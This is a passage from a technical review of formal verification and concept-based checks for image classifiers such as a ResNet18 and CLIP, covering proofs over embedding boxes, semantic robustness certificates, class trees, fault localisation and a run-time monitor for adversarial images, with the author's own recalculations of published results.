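Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations they found to noise in the input scope, meaning embeddings that don't belong to any real picture. A box contains many of these because it bounds each number in the embedding separately, regardless of how the numbers vary together.

In the two-number example, suppose three photographs of trucks have the embeddings (0.5, 0.1), (1, 0.3) and (2, 0.8). The rule holds on all three, with $\varepsilon$ at −0.12, −0.16 and −0.16. The smallest box around them runs from 0.5 to 2 for $w_1$ and from 0.1 to 0.8 for $w_2$, so it also contains (0.8, 0.8). The classifier calls that point a truck, but the rule fails there, with $\varepsilon = 0.32$. In the photographs, however, $w_2$ is never more than 0.4 times $w_1$. The counterexample combines the highest $w_2$ of any photograph with a fairly low $w_1$, and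 there may be no real picture that does this.

With 512 numbers the problem is far worse, because a box then has $2^{512}$ corners, about $10^{154}$, while RIVAL10 has about 26,000 photographs. The solver also tends toward the corners, because a linear program always has a best solution at a point where as many conditions hold exactly as there are variables. This program has 512 variables and only nine class conditions, so at least 503 of the numbers in that solution are at their lowest or highest allowed value.

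No photograph is likely to resemble the solver's counterexample, which has at least 503 values at the bounds of the truck box. Ignoring ties, each of the box's 1,024 bounds comes from one photograph. If about 2,600 photographs define the box, they average fewer than one such extreme value each.

A proof over the box covers every image whose embedding lies in the box, but a counterexample may be an embedding that no image produces. A failed check on the ResNet18 therefore does not establish whether any photograph breaks the rule. Extra conditions on how the numbers vary together, such as a limit on $w_2$ relative to $w_1$, would remove many of the false counterexamples. If these conditions were also limits on weighted sums, the problem would still be a linear program.

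### How many new photographs fall in the box?

Smaller boxes make proofs easier but cover fewer new photographs. As a rough calculation, suppose $n$ photographs define a box and a new photograph comes from the same source. For each of the 512 numbers, the chance that the new photograph has the lowest or highest value among all $n + 1$ is $2/(n+1)$. An average of $1{,}024/(n+1)$ of its numbers therefore fall outside the bounds, and a single one is enough to put the photograph outside the box.

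| Photographs that define the box | Average number of values out of bounds | Share of new photographs inside, if the numbers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 (all trucks) | 0.4 | 67% |
| 236 (one of 11 equal groups) | 4.3 | about 1% |
| 1 | 512 | 0% |

The numbers in a real embedding are not independent, so the true shares inside the first two boxes are probably higher. Still, the large A1 and A2 boxes, which had the larger violations, would cover most new trucks. The A3 boxes had smaller violations but might exclude most new trucks, even those that match a group's pattern. Mangal and colleagues report the violations for their boxes but not the share of held-out photographs that fall inside. That share is easy to measure, and a proof is hard to interpret without it.

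They acknowledge that their properties "hold only in small regions" and compare the results to local robustness proofs, which cover small pixel changes around one photograph. The comparison is fair for size, but the regions contain different kinds of images. The pictures in a pixel region look nearly identical, while a box of embeddings can include pictures that look quite different if the encoder represents them similarly. The box can also include meaningless grids of pixels that happen to produce a truck-like embedding, and a proof covers those as well.

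### Sound only relative to the map

A verification method is sound if everything it proves is true. Mangal and colleagues describe theirs as sound only with respect to the concept representation map. The solver proves that, for every embedding in the box that the head assigns to "truck", the vector $Mw + d$ makes a smaller angle with one text vector than with another. The conclusion that "the classifier sees wheels rather than ears" also depends on the map and on CLIP, and the solver does not check either.

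The two-number example shows how much can depend on this step. In the second box, the rule held with a margin of 0.04. Suppose a different set of captions moves the "ears" vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). The old and new vectors are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. But the violation becomes $0.6\,w_2 - 0.2\,w_1$, which reaches 0.12 at (1.5, 0.7), so the rule fails. The classifier and box have not changed, and both calculations are correct.

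An error in the map can also make a proof succeed when it shouldn't. If the vector for "wheels" measured how much a picture looks like a road scene, the solver could prove $wheels > ears$ for a large box, and nothing in the proof would reveal the mistake. An engineer couldn't check the definition of "wheels" by reading it, as they could in a proof about factorials, because it is a list of 512 numbers from a text encoder.

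Mangal and colleagues offer three defences. They test the map statistically before using it, they would not try to verify a concept that CLIP represents poorly, and they expect the scores to improve as vision-language models grow. They admit that these are strong assumptions. The statistical test is the weak point, because it checks only averages over a class. A proof covers every embedding in a box, so it needs scores that are right for individual pictures.

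### The reply on small regions, and later work

Mangal and colleagues conclude from their case study that proofs are possible even for very large models such as ResNet or CLIP. They applied the same method to CLIP's own classifications, which need no alignment map. Their conclusion is true in a limited sense, since the proof takes the large part of the network as given and covers only what comes after it. They call defining an input scope that contains only realistic images "an important open challenge".

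One option is to check the rules while the classifier is running. A run-time check needs no region, because it evaluates the rule on each new image individually. It would also do much of what a proof does. To rely on a proved box during operation, a system has to check that each new embedding lies inside it, which means comparing the embedding with up to 1,024 bounds. Evaluating $wheels > ears$ directly takes 512 multiplications and a sum, and it gives an answer whether or not the embedding lies in the box. The proof's remaining advantage is that an engineer has it before the system goes into use.

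Later plans by two of the same researchers do not include proofs over regions of embeddings. Mavridou and colleagues propose a set of tools for perception systems at NASA that uses the alignment map to collect statistics, find faults and flag unusual inputs at run time. When Gopinath and colleagues extracted rules from CLIP's internal values, they tested the rules on held-out images and also reported no proofs.

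Canizales and colleagues, who include three of the original researchers, also aim for a formal guarantee, but for one image at a time. They ask which concepts are enough to keep the image's prediction. They erase concepts from the embedding, which ideally brings each erased concept's score to zero and leaves the other scores alone. A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whichever combination of the remaining concepts is erased. With 18 concepts and two in the set, the other 16 give $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ combinations.

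Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one run by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that putting an erased concept back never changes the prediction away from the original class. The hardest case is then the embedding with all 16 other concepts erased. If the prediction stays the same there, putting concepts back one at a time cannot change it, so one run of the head is enough to check every combination. The guarantee covers a finite list of variants of a real image's embedding, which avoids the box and its corners. But it holds only if the head is monotonic, which they support with experiments but do not prove. They also note that erasing one concept can in practice change the strength of others.

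Dankworth and colleagues object to two features of the original approach. CLIP's text vectors may not separate words for similar shapes, such as "circle" and "octagon", and the check covers only one layer of the classifier. Simple visual concepts may be clearest in earlier layers and fade in later ones. Theorem 1 would allow cutting the classifier at an earlier layer, but the head would then include everything after the cut, and the check would no longer be a linear program.

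A proposed alternative starts from the pixels of a real image and searches for a small change that breaks a concept rule. For example, it might find a change after which the network still detects "red" and "octagonal" but no longer classifies the image as a stop sign. Any counterexample it finds is an actual input to the network, not an embedding that corresponds to no image. But the search can miss counterexamples, so finding none does not prove that the rule holds.

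## What can be certified about CLIP's own classifications?

When CLIP is itself the classifier under test, its class scores and concept scores come from the same embedding, so a proof needs no alignment map. Mangal and colleagues tried their truck and car rules on CLIP but could not prove any of them. Later work obtained exact guarantees for CLIP, but only along a single path through the embedding space rather than over a whole box.

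### Boxes around the average truck

The check is again a linear program. The unknown is now CLIP's own image embedding $z$, and the caption vectors of the ten classes replace the head's weights.

Mangal and colleagues chose the boxes differently this time. For each class, they computed the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each number in the embeddings across its training images, and set the bounds at $\mu_i \pm \gamma\sigma_i$, with $\gamma$ at 0.25, 1 or 2. To see whether such a box contains anything realistic, they gave the mean embedding of a class to an image generator guided by CLIP. The pictures for "car" were imperfect but had recognisable car features, although this tests only the centre of the box.

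The solver found a counterexample to every rule in every box. The largest violation was around 0.3 in the smallest boxes and about 6 in the largest. As with the ResNet18, these figures depend on the length of $z$. Mangal and colleagues conclude that either CLIP has a fault or the boxes are too permissive.

The boxes are also too small, in the sense that they probably contain almost no photographs. Averaged over the training images of a class, the sum

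$$\sum_{i=1}^{512} \left(\frac{z_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

is exactly 512, because each term averages 1. Inside the smallest box it can be at most $512 \times 0.25^2 = 32$. A photograph in that box would have to be far closer to the class average than photographs usually are. In the largest box, each number has about a 95% chance of falling within its bounds if it follows a bell curve. If the 512 numbers were also independent, all of them would do so for roughly one photograph in 20 billion. Real embeddings are not independent, so the true share is higher, but these boxes are nothing like the ones for the ResNet18, which contained all the photographs that defined them.

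A still smaller box would have allowed proofs. In this linear program, each equal widening of the box adds at most as much to the largest violation as the one before it. For a rule whose violation rises from 0.3 at $\gamma = 0.25$ to 6 at $\gamma = 2$, the average increase is about 3.3 per unit of $\gamma$. Below $\gamma = 0.25$, the violation must fall at least that fast as the box shrinks, so it reaches zero by about $\gamma = 0.16$. The proof would then cover only a region around the average truck that probably contains no actual truck.

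### Guarantees for small pixel changes

Other researchers have certified CLIP against small changes to the pixels. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, use a method that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes CLIP's most frequent answer. This majority vote defines a new, "smoothed" classifier. If its top class wins with probability at least $p > 1/2$, no pixel change smaller than

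$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is its Euclidean length. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.32. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a colour picture, that is about a fifth of one brightness step per number.

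The guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the program estimates $p$ from samples. Changing the captions also requires a new certificate. Nirala and colleagues speed up recertification by storing the embeddings of the noisy copies, which do not depend on the captions. In one ImageNet test, this made certification for new captions 46 times as fast.

Such a certificate covers some attacks, but not a change of shape or background.

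### Turning an image towards a phrase

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for certifying a classification against a change that the user names. The main example is making a photograph of gyoza, a Japanese dumpling, more "triangular". The method needs only two phrases to specify the change, whereas earlier methods for such changes relied on an image generator that needed training data for each kind of change.

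Let $z$ be the image's embedding, $u_a$ the embedding of a source phrase ("A photo of a gyoza") and $u_{a'}$ that of a target phrase ("A photo of triangular gyoza"). All three have length 1. The method has four steps:

1. Take the plane that contains $u_a$ and $u_{a'}$. Its first axis $e_1$ is $u_a$. Its second axis $e_2$ is the part of $u_{a'}$ at right angles to $u_a$, scaled to length 1.
2. Split the image's embedding into a part in the plane and a part at right angles to it: $z = z_\parallel + z_\perp$.
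3. Describe $z_\parallel$ by its length $r$ and its angle $\varphi_a$ from the first axis.
4. Rotate $z_\parallel$ within the plane and leave $z_\perp$ alone:

$$\gamma(\varphi) = r(\cos\varphi\; e_1 + \sin\varphi\; e_2) + z_\perp .$$

At $\varphi = \varphi_a$ this is the original embedding. The length stays at 1 because the rotation changes neither $r$ nor $z_\perp$. The rotation ends at the angle of the target phrase or of a reference photograph that shows the target property. Yang and colleagues rescale the angle so that the extent of the change runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

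With "triangular" as the target, CLIP classifies the photograph as "gyoza" up to an extent of 0.77 and then as "samosa", a pastry that is usually triangular. With "soft" as the target, the class changes to "dumplings" at 0.63, and with "on a plate" it never changes. Turning a samosa image's embedding towards "round" changes its class to "gyoza". These changes are plausible, but the extent is a share of an angle, so 0.77 doesn't mean that the dumpling is 77% triangular.

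### Where the class changes

Let $u_c$ and $u_k$ be the caption embeddings of two classes. Class $c$ outscores class $k$ on the rotated embedding when $\gamma(\varphi) \cdot (u_c - u_k)$ is positive. Inserting the formula for $\gamma(\varphi)$ gives

$$m(\varphi) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

with

$$A = r\,e_1\cdot(u_c - u_k),\quad B = r\,e_2\cdot(u_c - u_k),\quad C = z_\perp\cdot(u_c - u_k).$$

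The two classes tie where $m(\varphi) = 0$. A sum of a cosine and a sine is a single shifted cosine, so with $R = \sqrt{A^2 + B^2}$ and $\psi$ as the angle of the point $(A, B)$, the condition becomes

$$R\cos(\varphi - \psi) = -C, \quad\text{so}\quad \varphi = \psi \pm \arccos(-C/R).$$

If $|C|$ is larger than $R$, the equation has no solution and the same class scores higher at every angle. Otherwise, the higher-scoring class changes at most twice in a full turn. A program solves this equation for every pair of classes (499,500 pairs for the thousand classes of ImageNet) and sorts the resulting angles. The ranking of the classes is constant between two neighbouring angles, so one evaluation gives CLIP's answer for the whole interval. The result is exact and requires no sampling or optimisation.

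Yang and colleagues certify only the predicted class, but replacing the two class captions with concept vectors would give the exact intervals on which $wheels > ears$ holds.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rest of the picture affects the result. Let "gyoza" be (1, 0, 0), "triangular gyoza" (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "samosa" (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The third number represents a fried crust and is zero for both gyoza phrases. The target phrase, "triangular gyoza", is at 36.9° from "gyoza", and all three photographs start at 0°.

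| Photograph | Embedding | "Samosa" takes the lead at | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fried gyoza | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 7.0° | 0.19 |
| Crust neither fried nor pale | (1, 0, 0) | 26.6° | 0.72 |
| Pale, steamed gyoza | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 46.2° | beyond the target |

The fried gyoza already resembles a samosa, so a small turn is enough to change its classification. The steamed one's classification stays "gyoza" all the way to the target.

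### Agreement with images that really change

Yang and colleagues tested whether the path built from phrases matches real changes. They collected sequences of images in which a property changes gradually, fitted an arc through their embeddings, and compared the share of the arc that kept the original class with the share of the path that did. For example, shares of 70% and 77% give a discrepancy of 7 percentage points. They tested only CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder.

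The baseline was ExactLine, a 2019 method that finds every class change on a straight line between two images. Such a line is a cross-fade, and its halfway image shows both objects as half-transparent, so ExactLine is a fairly easy baseline to beat for changes in shape or viewpoint.

For a controlled comparison, the researchers used multimodal language models to generate image sequences from photographs of pets, flowers and food, and discarded sequences with obvious faults. Across the ten combinations of dataset and property, the discrepancy averages 12.6 points for ExactLine, 7.0 when a phrase sets the end of the path, and 4.5 when a reference image does. The reference-image method has an advantage because its reference image is the final picture of the sequence used for the comparison.

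For real photographs, they used eight datasets and 24 combinations. The results vary widely:

| Dataset and property | ExactLine | End set by a phrase | End set by an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, viewpoint | 31.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Human actions, viewpoint | 30.1 | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| Textures, colour | 29.9 | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| Aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Aircraft, background | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
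| Caltech101 (everyday objects), style | 10.5 | 11.9 | 7.8 |

Yang and colleagues write that their method "consistently outperforms ExactLine", but the phrase-only version does worse than ExactLine in the last two rows and slightly worse for the colour of food in the generated images. At least eight of its 24 results on real photographs are exactly zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a result can be zero because the class never changes on the reference arc, in which case the test gives little information about where CLIP's boundaries are.

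The real sequences also depend on CLIP. The researchers grouped photographs by their CLIP embeddings, ranked the groups by similarity to a phrase, and picked suitable pictures by hand from the top groups. CLIP's text encoder both defines the path and helped order the sequence, so the two should agree fairly well even if CLIP represents the word's meaning incorrectly. The generated images are better evidence because CLIP did not order them.

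### Does moving towards a phrase add the property?

The formula certifies CLIP's answer for the vectors $\gamma(\varphi)$. That guarantee applies to pictures only if $\gamma(\varphi)$ is close to the embedding of a picture of the same dumpling with a more triangular shape.

The rotation moves the embedding surprisingly little. The cosine similarity between the rotated and original embeddings is

$$\cos(\gamma(\varphi), z) = 1 - r^2\big(1 - \cos(\varphi - \varphi_a)\big).$$

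CLIP's image-text cosines usually lie between 0.1 and 0.4, so $r$ is probably not much above 0.4. With $r = 0.4$, even a turn of 45° leaves a cosine of 0.95 between the original and turned embeddings. Yang and colleagues illustrated the end of the gyoza path with the most similar photographs in the dataset, which were samosas with a cosine of at most 0.92. The "triangular" embedding is therefore probably still closer to the original gyoza than to any of these samosas.

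The rotation itself can also lower the score for "gyoza". If the source phrase is also the class caption, as it appears to be here, that score is $r\cos\varphi$, which falls as the angle grows from zero. The switch to "samosa" may therefore come partly from moving away from "gyoza", although a triangular gyoza should still be classified as "gyoza".

Yang and colleagues tested the assumption in several ways. In one experiment, they ordered new images along the direction from one class's average image embedding to another's. The share of images from the second class rose steadily along this direction in all four datasets. But the direction comes from images, whereas the certificate uses phrases. The paired classes, such as an airplane cabin and a desert, also differ in much more than one property.

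In an independent study, *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether a single direction in embedding space orders photographs correctly by a property such as age. For CLIP, they compared a direction learned from labelled images with directions taken from a single phrase and from the difference between two opposite phrases. Of these methods, the difference between phrases is most similar to the rotation in the semantic plane. The table gives rank correlations with the true order, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

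| Property | One phrase | Difference of two phrases | Learned from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's age (Adience) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| How recent a photograph is | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Size of a crowd (UCF-QNRF) | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Image quality (KonIQ-10k) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

CLIP's image embeddings contain usable directions for these properties, but phrases are a poor way to find them. The results for phrases are also optimistic, because the researchers searched through 500 single phrases and 100 pairs. For age on Adience, a direction from two photographs, one from each end of the age range, scored about 0.75, nearly as high as the difference between two phrases.

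Yang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the embeddings have meaningful structure. That is fair for directions learned from images, but their certificates depend on directions from text. Using a reference image to set the end angle doesn't remove this dependence, because the two phrases still define the plane.

Even directions learned from images can mix properties. Sonthalia and colleagues found that the age directions from two collections of faces had a cosine similarity of only 0.36, and that one of them had a cosine similarity of 0.22 with the direction for image quality. Moving an embedding along such a direction would change other properties as well as age.

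### An allowance for error

Yang and colleagues add an allowance for mismatch between text and images. Suppose the true embedding of the changed picture is within a distance $\delta$ of $\gamma(\varphi)$. This mismatch can change the lead of class $c$ over class $k$ by at most $\delta\,\lVert u_c - u_k\rVert$. If the lead at $\gamma(\varphi)$ is larger than this for every rival class $k$, CLIP also assigns the true embedding to class $c$.

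This result is correct, but it is useful only if the allowance $\delta$, a bound on the distance between matching images and texts, is small. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.4 are $\sqrt{2 - 0.8} \approx 1.10$ apart, and lower cosines make the distance larger. Because $\gamma(\varphi)$ has length 1, the lead of one class over another can never exceed $\lVert u_c - u_k\rVert$, so the condition can't be met when $\delta$ is 1 or more. On CLIP's usual scores, $\delta$ is therefore too large for any classification to be certified.

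A more favourable reading would set $\delta$ to the distance between the path and photographs of the changed object. Even the samosa photographs nearest to the end of the gyoza path, which have a cosine of 0.92 with it, are 0.40 away. With $\delta$ at 0.40 and a cosine of 0.8 between two class captions, the winning class would need a lead of about 0.25, which is nearly the whole range of CLIP's usual scores.

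Yang and colleagues tried a range of values for $\delta$ rather than measuring the real mismatch. They acknowledge that the bound becomes conservative when the gap between image and text embeddings is large. They also warn against treating the certificates as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use.

### Checking how CLIP groups its classes

CLIP's captions and images can also be checked against human knowledge for a list of classes at once. In their 2026 study of class trees, Schwalbe and colleagues start with the average embedding of each class and repeatedly merge the two most similar groups until one tree remains. They name each group after the closest entry in WordNet, a large dictionary of related words, and compare the tree with the human taxonomies SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago.

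The comparison scores every link between a group and a subgroup. For each group, a program finds the most specific category in the taxonomy that covers all the group's classes. A link scores 1 if the taxonomy leads from the group's category down to the subgroup's in at most two steps, less if the route is longer, and 0 if there is no route. A link from "animal" to "canine" scores 1 even though it skips "mammal", while a link from "canine" to "equine" scores 0. The tree's consistency is the average score of its links.

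Across 156 trees (13 models, four datasets and embeddings from images, text or both), those with higher zero-shot accuracy tended to have lower consistency. The correlations were −0.46 for SUMO, −0.22 for OpenCyc and −0.30 for Yago. Schwalbe and colleagues call this a consistent trade-off between telling classes apart and grouping them as people do.

Much of the pattern may come from the datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten easy classes, with an average accuracy of 87% and a SUMO consistency of about 0.8. CUB has 200 bird species, with an average accuracy of 49% and a consistency of about 0.98, perhaps because any classes grouped together are all birds. Pooling the two datasets produces a negative correlation even if no model has to sacrifice accuracy for consistency. When each model's results in the study are averaged, the correlation between accuracy and consistency is about +0.4 for SUMO, +0.5 for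 Yago and zero for OpenCyc. The most accurate model, a version of SigLIP, also had the highest consistency with SUMO and Yago. A user choosing between these models therefore has little reason to expect a trade-off.

Changing an existing model's tree did reduce accuracy. Schwalbe and colleagues trained a small network to transform CIFAR-10 embeddings so that two classes would swap places in the tree. For a large CLIP model, zero-shot accuracy with captions fell from 94.6% to 73.2%.

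A plausible tree also guarantees little about individual answers. If CLIP classifies an image by following the tree from the top and choosing the closer group at each fork, it can choose the wrong group and miss a class it would have found by comparing the image with all the classes directly. On ImageNet, this method averaged 18% accuracy across models and types of embedding, compared with 67.5% for ordinary zero-shot classification. The tree describes how the class embeddings are arranged, but for long lists of classes it doesn't describe well how CLIP classifies images.

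The text and image trees also differ greatly within one model. For the CLIP encoder that Yang and colleagues used, the average distance between the two trees was 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two random trees over a thousand classes are about 0.54 apart. The measure is strict, and the average mixes short and long lists of classes. Still, this is another reason to doubt that a plane through two text embeddings matches how CLIP arranges images.

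## Can concept checks find, explain and flag a classifier's errors?

Concept scores can also help with tasks that require no proof, such as explaining why a classifier gets a picture wrong or flagging doubtful answers. Hu and colleagues tried both in the RIVAL10 case study, using a ResNet18, a CLIP model and an alignment map between them. The ResNet18 misclassifies 163 of the test photographs. CLIP classifies 145 of those correctly, so they can compare the two networks on photographs that only the ResNet18 gets wrong.

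### Every comparison in one table

The basic tool is the semantic heatmap, a table of 324 cells with the 18 concepts as both rows and columns. The cell in row $A$ and column $B$ stands for the strength predicate $A > B$. Each cell contains 1 or 0 for a single image, depending on whether the predicate is true or false, and the satisfaction probability for a set of images. Hu and colleagues group images by their true class or by the class the ResNet18 predicts.

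To compare two groups, such as correctly classified and misclassified trucks, they subtract one heatmap from the other cell by cell and ignore the sign:

$$H_{diff}[i,j] = |H_1[i,j] - H_2[i,j]|.$$

In the resulting differential heatmap, large values mark the predicates on which the groups differ most, but they don't show which group satisfies each predicate more often.

Many of a heatmap's 324 cells are redundant. Eighteen compare a concept with itself and are always false. The others form mirror pairs such as $ears > tail$ and $tail > ears$, and barring ties, exactly one of each pair is true. The heatmap of a single image therefore has 153 true cells, and the ranking of the 18 concepts determines which ones they are.

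### Is the encoder or the head at fault?

Before repairing a classifier, an engineer needs to know which part of it to repair. Hu and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Take a photograph that the ResNet18 misclassifies and CLIP classifies correctly.
2. Map the ResNet18's embedding into CLIP's space and choose the class whose caption fits it best.
3. If that class is wrong, count an encoder error. If it is right, count a head error.

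The procedure counts a head error when CLIP's captions can recover the right class from the mapped embedding, because the embedding was then probably good enough. When both parts are at fault, it counts only an encoder error, because a new encoder would need a new head anyway. The ship whose mapped embedding gave "frog" therefore counts as an encoder error. Another ship's mapped embedding gives "ship", but the ResNet18's own head outputs "dog", so this counts as a head error.

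Of the 145 usable photographs, 61 count as encoder errors and 84 as head errors.

The second step is also a linear classifier on the ResNet18's embedding $z$. Its score for class $k$ is $q_k \cdot (Mz + d)$, where $q_k$ is the class's caption vector scaled to length 1. This is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$ plus a constant, like a score from the ResNet18's own head. A head error is therefore a photograph that one linear head gets wrong and another gets right. It shows that the embedding contains enough information to identify the class, but not that the ResNet18's head has a defect, since any two heads disagree on some pictures.

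### Damaging the network on purpose

To test the procedure, Hu and colleagues damaged known parts of the network by replacing some of its weights with random numbers, then counted the errors again.

| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Encoder (two neurons in each convolutional layer) | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Block 3, treated as part of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |
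| Block 3, treated as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 |

Damage to the whole encoder produced mostly encoder errors, and damage to the head produced mostly head errors. The 405 exceptions in the second row are unsurprising, because even if the damaged embeddings had nothing to do with the pictures, matching them to captions would still give the right one of ten classes about a tenth of the time.

However, the damage was severe. Both damaged networks misclassified roughly 95% of the test photographs that CLIP classifies correctly, which are more than 4,900 of the 5,000. The undamaged ResNet18 misclassifies 3% of the test set, and its faults may be much harder to locate.

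The test on the head also measures how often the procedure's second step goes wrong by itself. Although the encoder was intact, the mapped embedding gave the wrong class for 101 of 4,672 photographs, or 2.2%. At most 61 of these can be encoder errors of the original ResNet18, so the mapped embedding gives a wrong class for at least 40 photographs that the original network classifies correctly. The 2.2% rate is low compared with 42% among the ResNet18's real errors, so a wrong mapped class does indicate a problem, though the problem may only be that the picture is hard for any linear head.

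The ResNet18's encoder contains four groups of layers called residual blocks, and this time the researchers damaged only the third. The procedure assigned 72% of the errors to the head, even though the fault was in the encoder. The researchers then moved the cut between encoder and head so that block 3 belonged to the head, and fitted a new map from the output of block 2. The share of errors assigned to the head rose to 90%. Hu and colleagues call the first result surprising and stress that the increase is in the right direction, which might one day help locate a fault in a particular layer.

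The damage may have moved the embeddings enough for the old head to misclassify them, while leaving enough information for CLIP's captions to work. The procedure then reports a head error, although the head has not changed. Some of the 84 head errors in the undamaged network could have the same cause.

Damage to block 3 cannot affect the output of block 2, so the 438 wrong classes in the last row of the table come from an intact part of the network. They make up 10.3% of the errors in that test, compared with 2.2% for the original map. Yet $R^2$ fell only from 0.786 to 0.749, and Hu and colleagues describe the two maps as comparable. A small drop in an alignment map's $R^2$ can evidently accompany a large rise in wrong classes, though part of that rise may occur because block 2's output lacks information that only the later layers extract.

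### Which concepts go wrong?

Hu and colleagues also examine what the network failed to recognise, using trucks as an example. The ResNet18 misclassifies 28 trucks. CLIP classifies 22 of these correctly, and those 22 split into 8 encoder errors and 14 head errors. The researchers compared each group's heatmap with that of the correctly classified trucks.

The average difference across all 324 cells was 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. Hu and colleagues explain this gap by noting that the heatmap describes the encoder's output, so a fault in the encoder should disturb more predicates. Among the 72 predicates expected for trucks, ten differed by 0.25 to 0.45 in the encoder group. Four of these were about "wheels", such as $wheels > wings$, and four were about "text", such as $text > horns$. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model seems to be faulty on images containing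 wheels or text.

Chance alone produces differences of similar size in groups this small. As a rough guide, if the satisfaction probabilities of correctly classified trucks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, random groups of 8 and 14 such trucks would differ from the full set by about 0.10 and 0.08 on average. The observed values are 0.115 and 0.077, so most of the gap between them could come from the sizes of the groups. In a group of eight trucks, a difference of 0.25 amounts to two photographs. One low score for "wheels" can also reverse all four predicates about "wheels", so they are not four separate findings.

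The heatmaps also come from the same mapped embeddings used to identify encoder errors. An embedding that is more like a frog's than a truck's will naturally have less truck-like concept scores. Retraining the network on more pictures with visible wheels and checking whether the errors disappear would be a better test, but Hu and colleagues leave this for future work.

### What an attack changes

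Hu and colleagues also studied adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Their main method was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, within a set limit. With a limit of 8 out of 255 brightness steps for each colour value, the ResNet18's accuracy fell to 0%. The procedure assigned 93.27% of these errors to the encoder.

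This result is best treated as a test of the procedure, because the answer is largely known in advance. Changing the pixels can affect the head's output only by changing the embedding, and the head classified nearly all the photographs correctly before the attack. The procedure should therefore attribute almost all the errors to the encoder, and it does so for 93% of them.

Comparing heatmaps from before and after the attack shows which orderings stay nearly the same. Hu and colleagues call a predicate robust if it changes by at most 0.05, as $rectangular > horns$ and $long > ears$ did for trucks. Most of the 72 expected predicates changed by more, including $wheels > tail$ and $metallic > \text{long-snout}$.

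A second PGD attack left the accuracy at 96.3%, and they conclude that the ResNet18 is robust to it. This attack limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to 8/255, whereas the first applied that limit to the change in each value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as the fraction suggests, a change spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values can move each one by only about 0.02 brightness steps. The first attack could move each value 388 times as far, so the high accuracy under the second is weak evidence that the network is robust.

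### Raising an alarm at run time

The true class is unknown at run time, so a monitor has to use the predicted class. For each class, Hu and colleagues prepare two heatmaps in advance, one summarising images that the ResNet18 correctly assigned to the class and one summarising adversarial images that it wrongly assigned to the class. They set every satisfaction probability of at least 0.6 to 1 and all others to 0.

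The monitor then compares the heatmap of each new image with each summary using intersection over union (IoU), the number of cells that are 1 in both the heatmap and the summary divided by the number that are 1 in at least one of them. If the heatmap overlaps more with the adversarial summary, the monitor raises an alarm.

In an invented example for the class "truck" with only three concepts, the correct summary contains $wheels > ears$ and $wheels > tail$, and the adversarial summary contains $wheels > ears$ and $tail > ears$.

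| Ranking on the new image | IoU with correct summary | IoU with adversarial summary | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheels, ears, tail | 2/3 | 1/4 | no |
| tail, wheels, ears | 1/4 | 2/3 | yes |

In both images "wheels" scores higher than "ears", so this predicate alone could not distinguish them. The alarm depends on where "tail", a concept irrelevant to trucks, ranks. Hu and colleagues saw this pattern in their data. Adversarial images classified as trucks satisfied most of the expected truck predicates but differed on the others.

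The comparison probably favours the verdict "correct". A single image always has 153 ones, so its IoU with a summary that has $K$ ones is at most $K/153$. Adversarial images in a class come from nine other classes, so fewer of their predicates are likely to reach the 0.6 cut-off, which would give their summary a smaller $K$ and a lower maximum IoU.

The researchers used 75% of the images to build the summaries and the remaining 25% to test the monitor. FAB and FGSM are two other attack methods.

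| Kind of fault | Faulty images flagged | Sound images not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit on each value | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD, limit on Euclidean length | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

In their introduction, Hu and colleagues claim about 80% detection accuracy for both adversarial images and misclassifications. For adversarial images, the average of the two columns without the fourth row is 78%, so the claim is about right if it refers to that average. The share of attacked images flagged in those four tests is lower, averaging 68%.

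For ordinary misclassifications, the claim conflicts with the total of 16.3%, which also conflicts with the results for the individual classes. The monitor flagged between 50% and 100% of the misclassified images in every class, with an average of 74%, so the total can't be below 50%. The 95.1% for sound images doesn't fit the class results either, because they average 72% and only one of the ten, for birds, is higher than 95.1%. For the five kinds of attack, the totals are within a percentage point of the class averages.

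Hu and colleagues attribute the weak total to the small number of misclassifications available for building the summaries. This shortage would weaken the class results too, so it doesn't explain why the total doesn't match them. The total may come from a different calculation, such as one using a single pair of summaries for all ten classes, or it may be a mistake.

The class results are also very uncertain. A quarter of 163 errors is about 41 images, or about four per class, so the highlighted 80% for trucks is probably four images out of five. For equines (horses and similar animals), the monitor flagged 92% of the correct answers.

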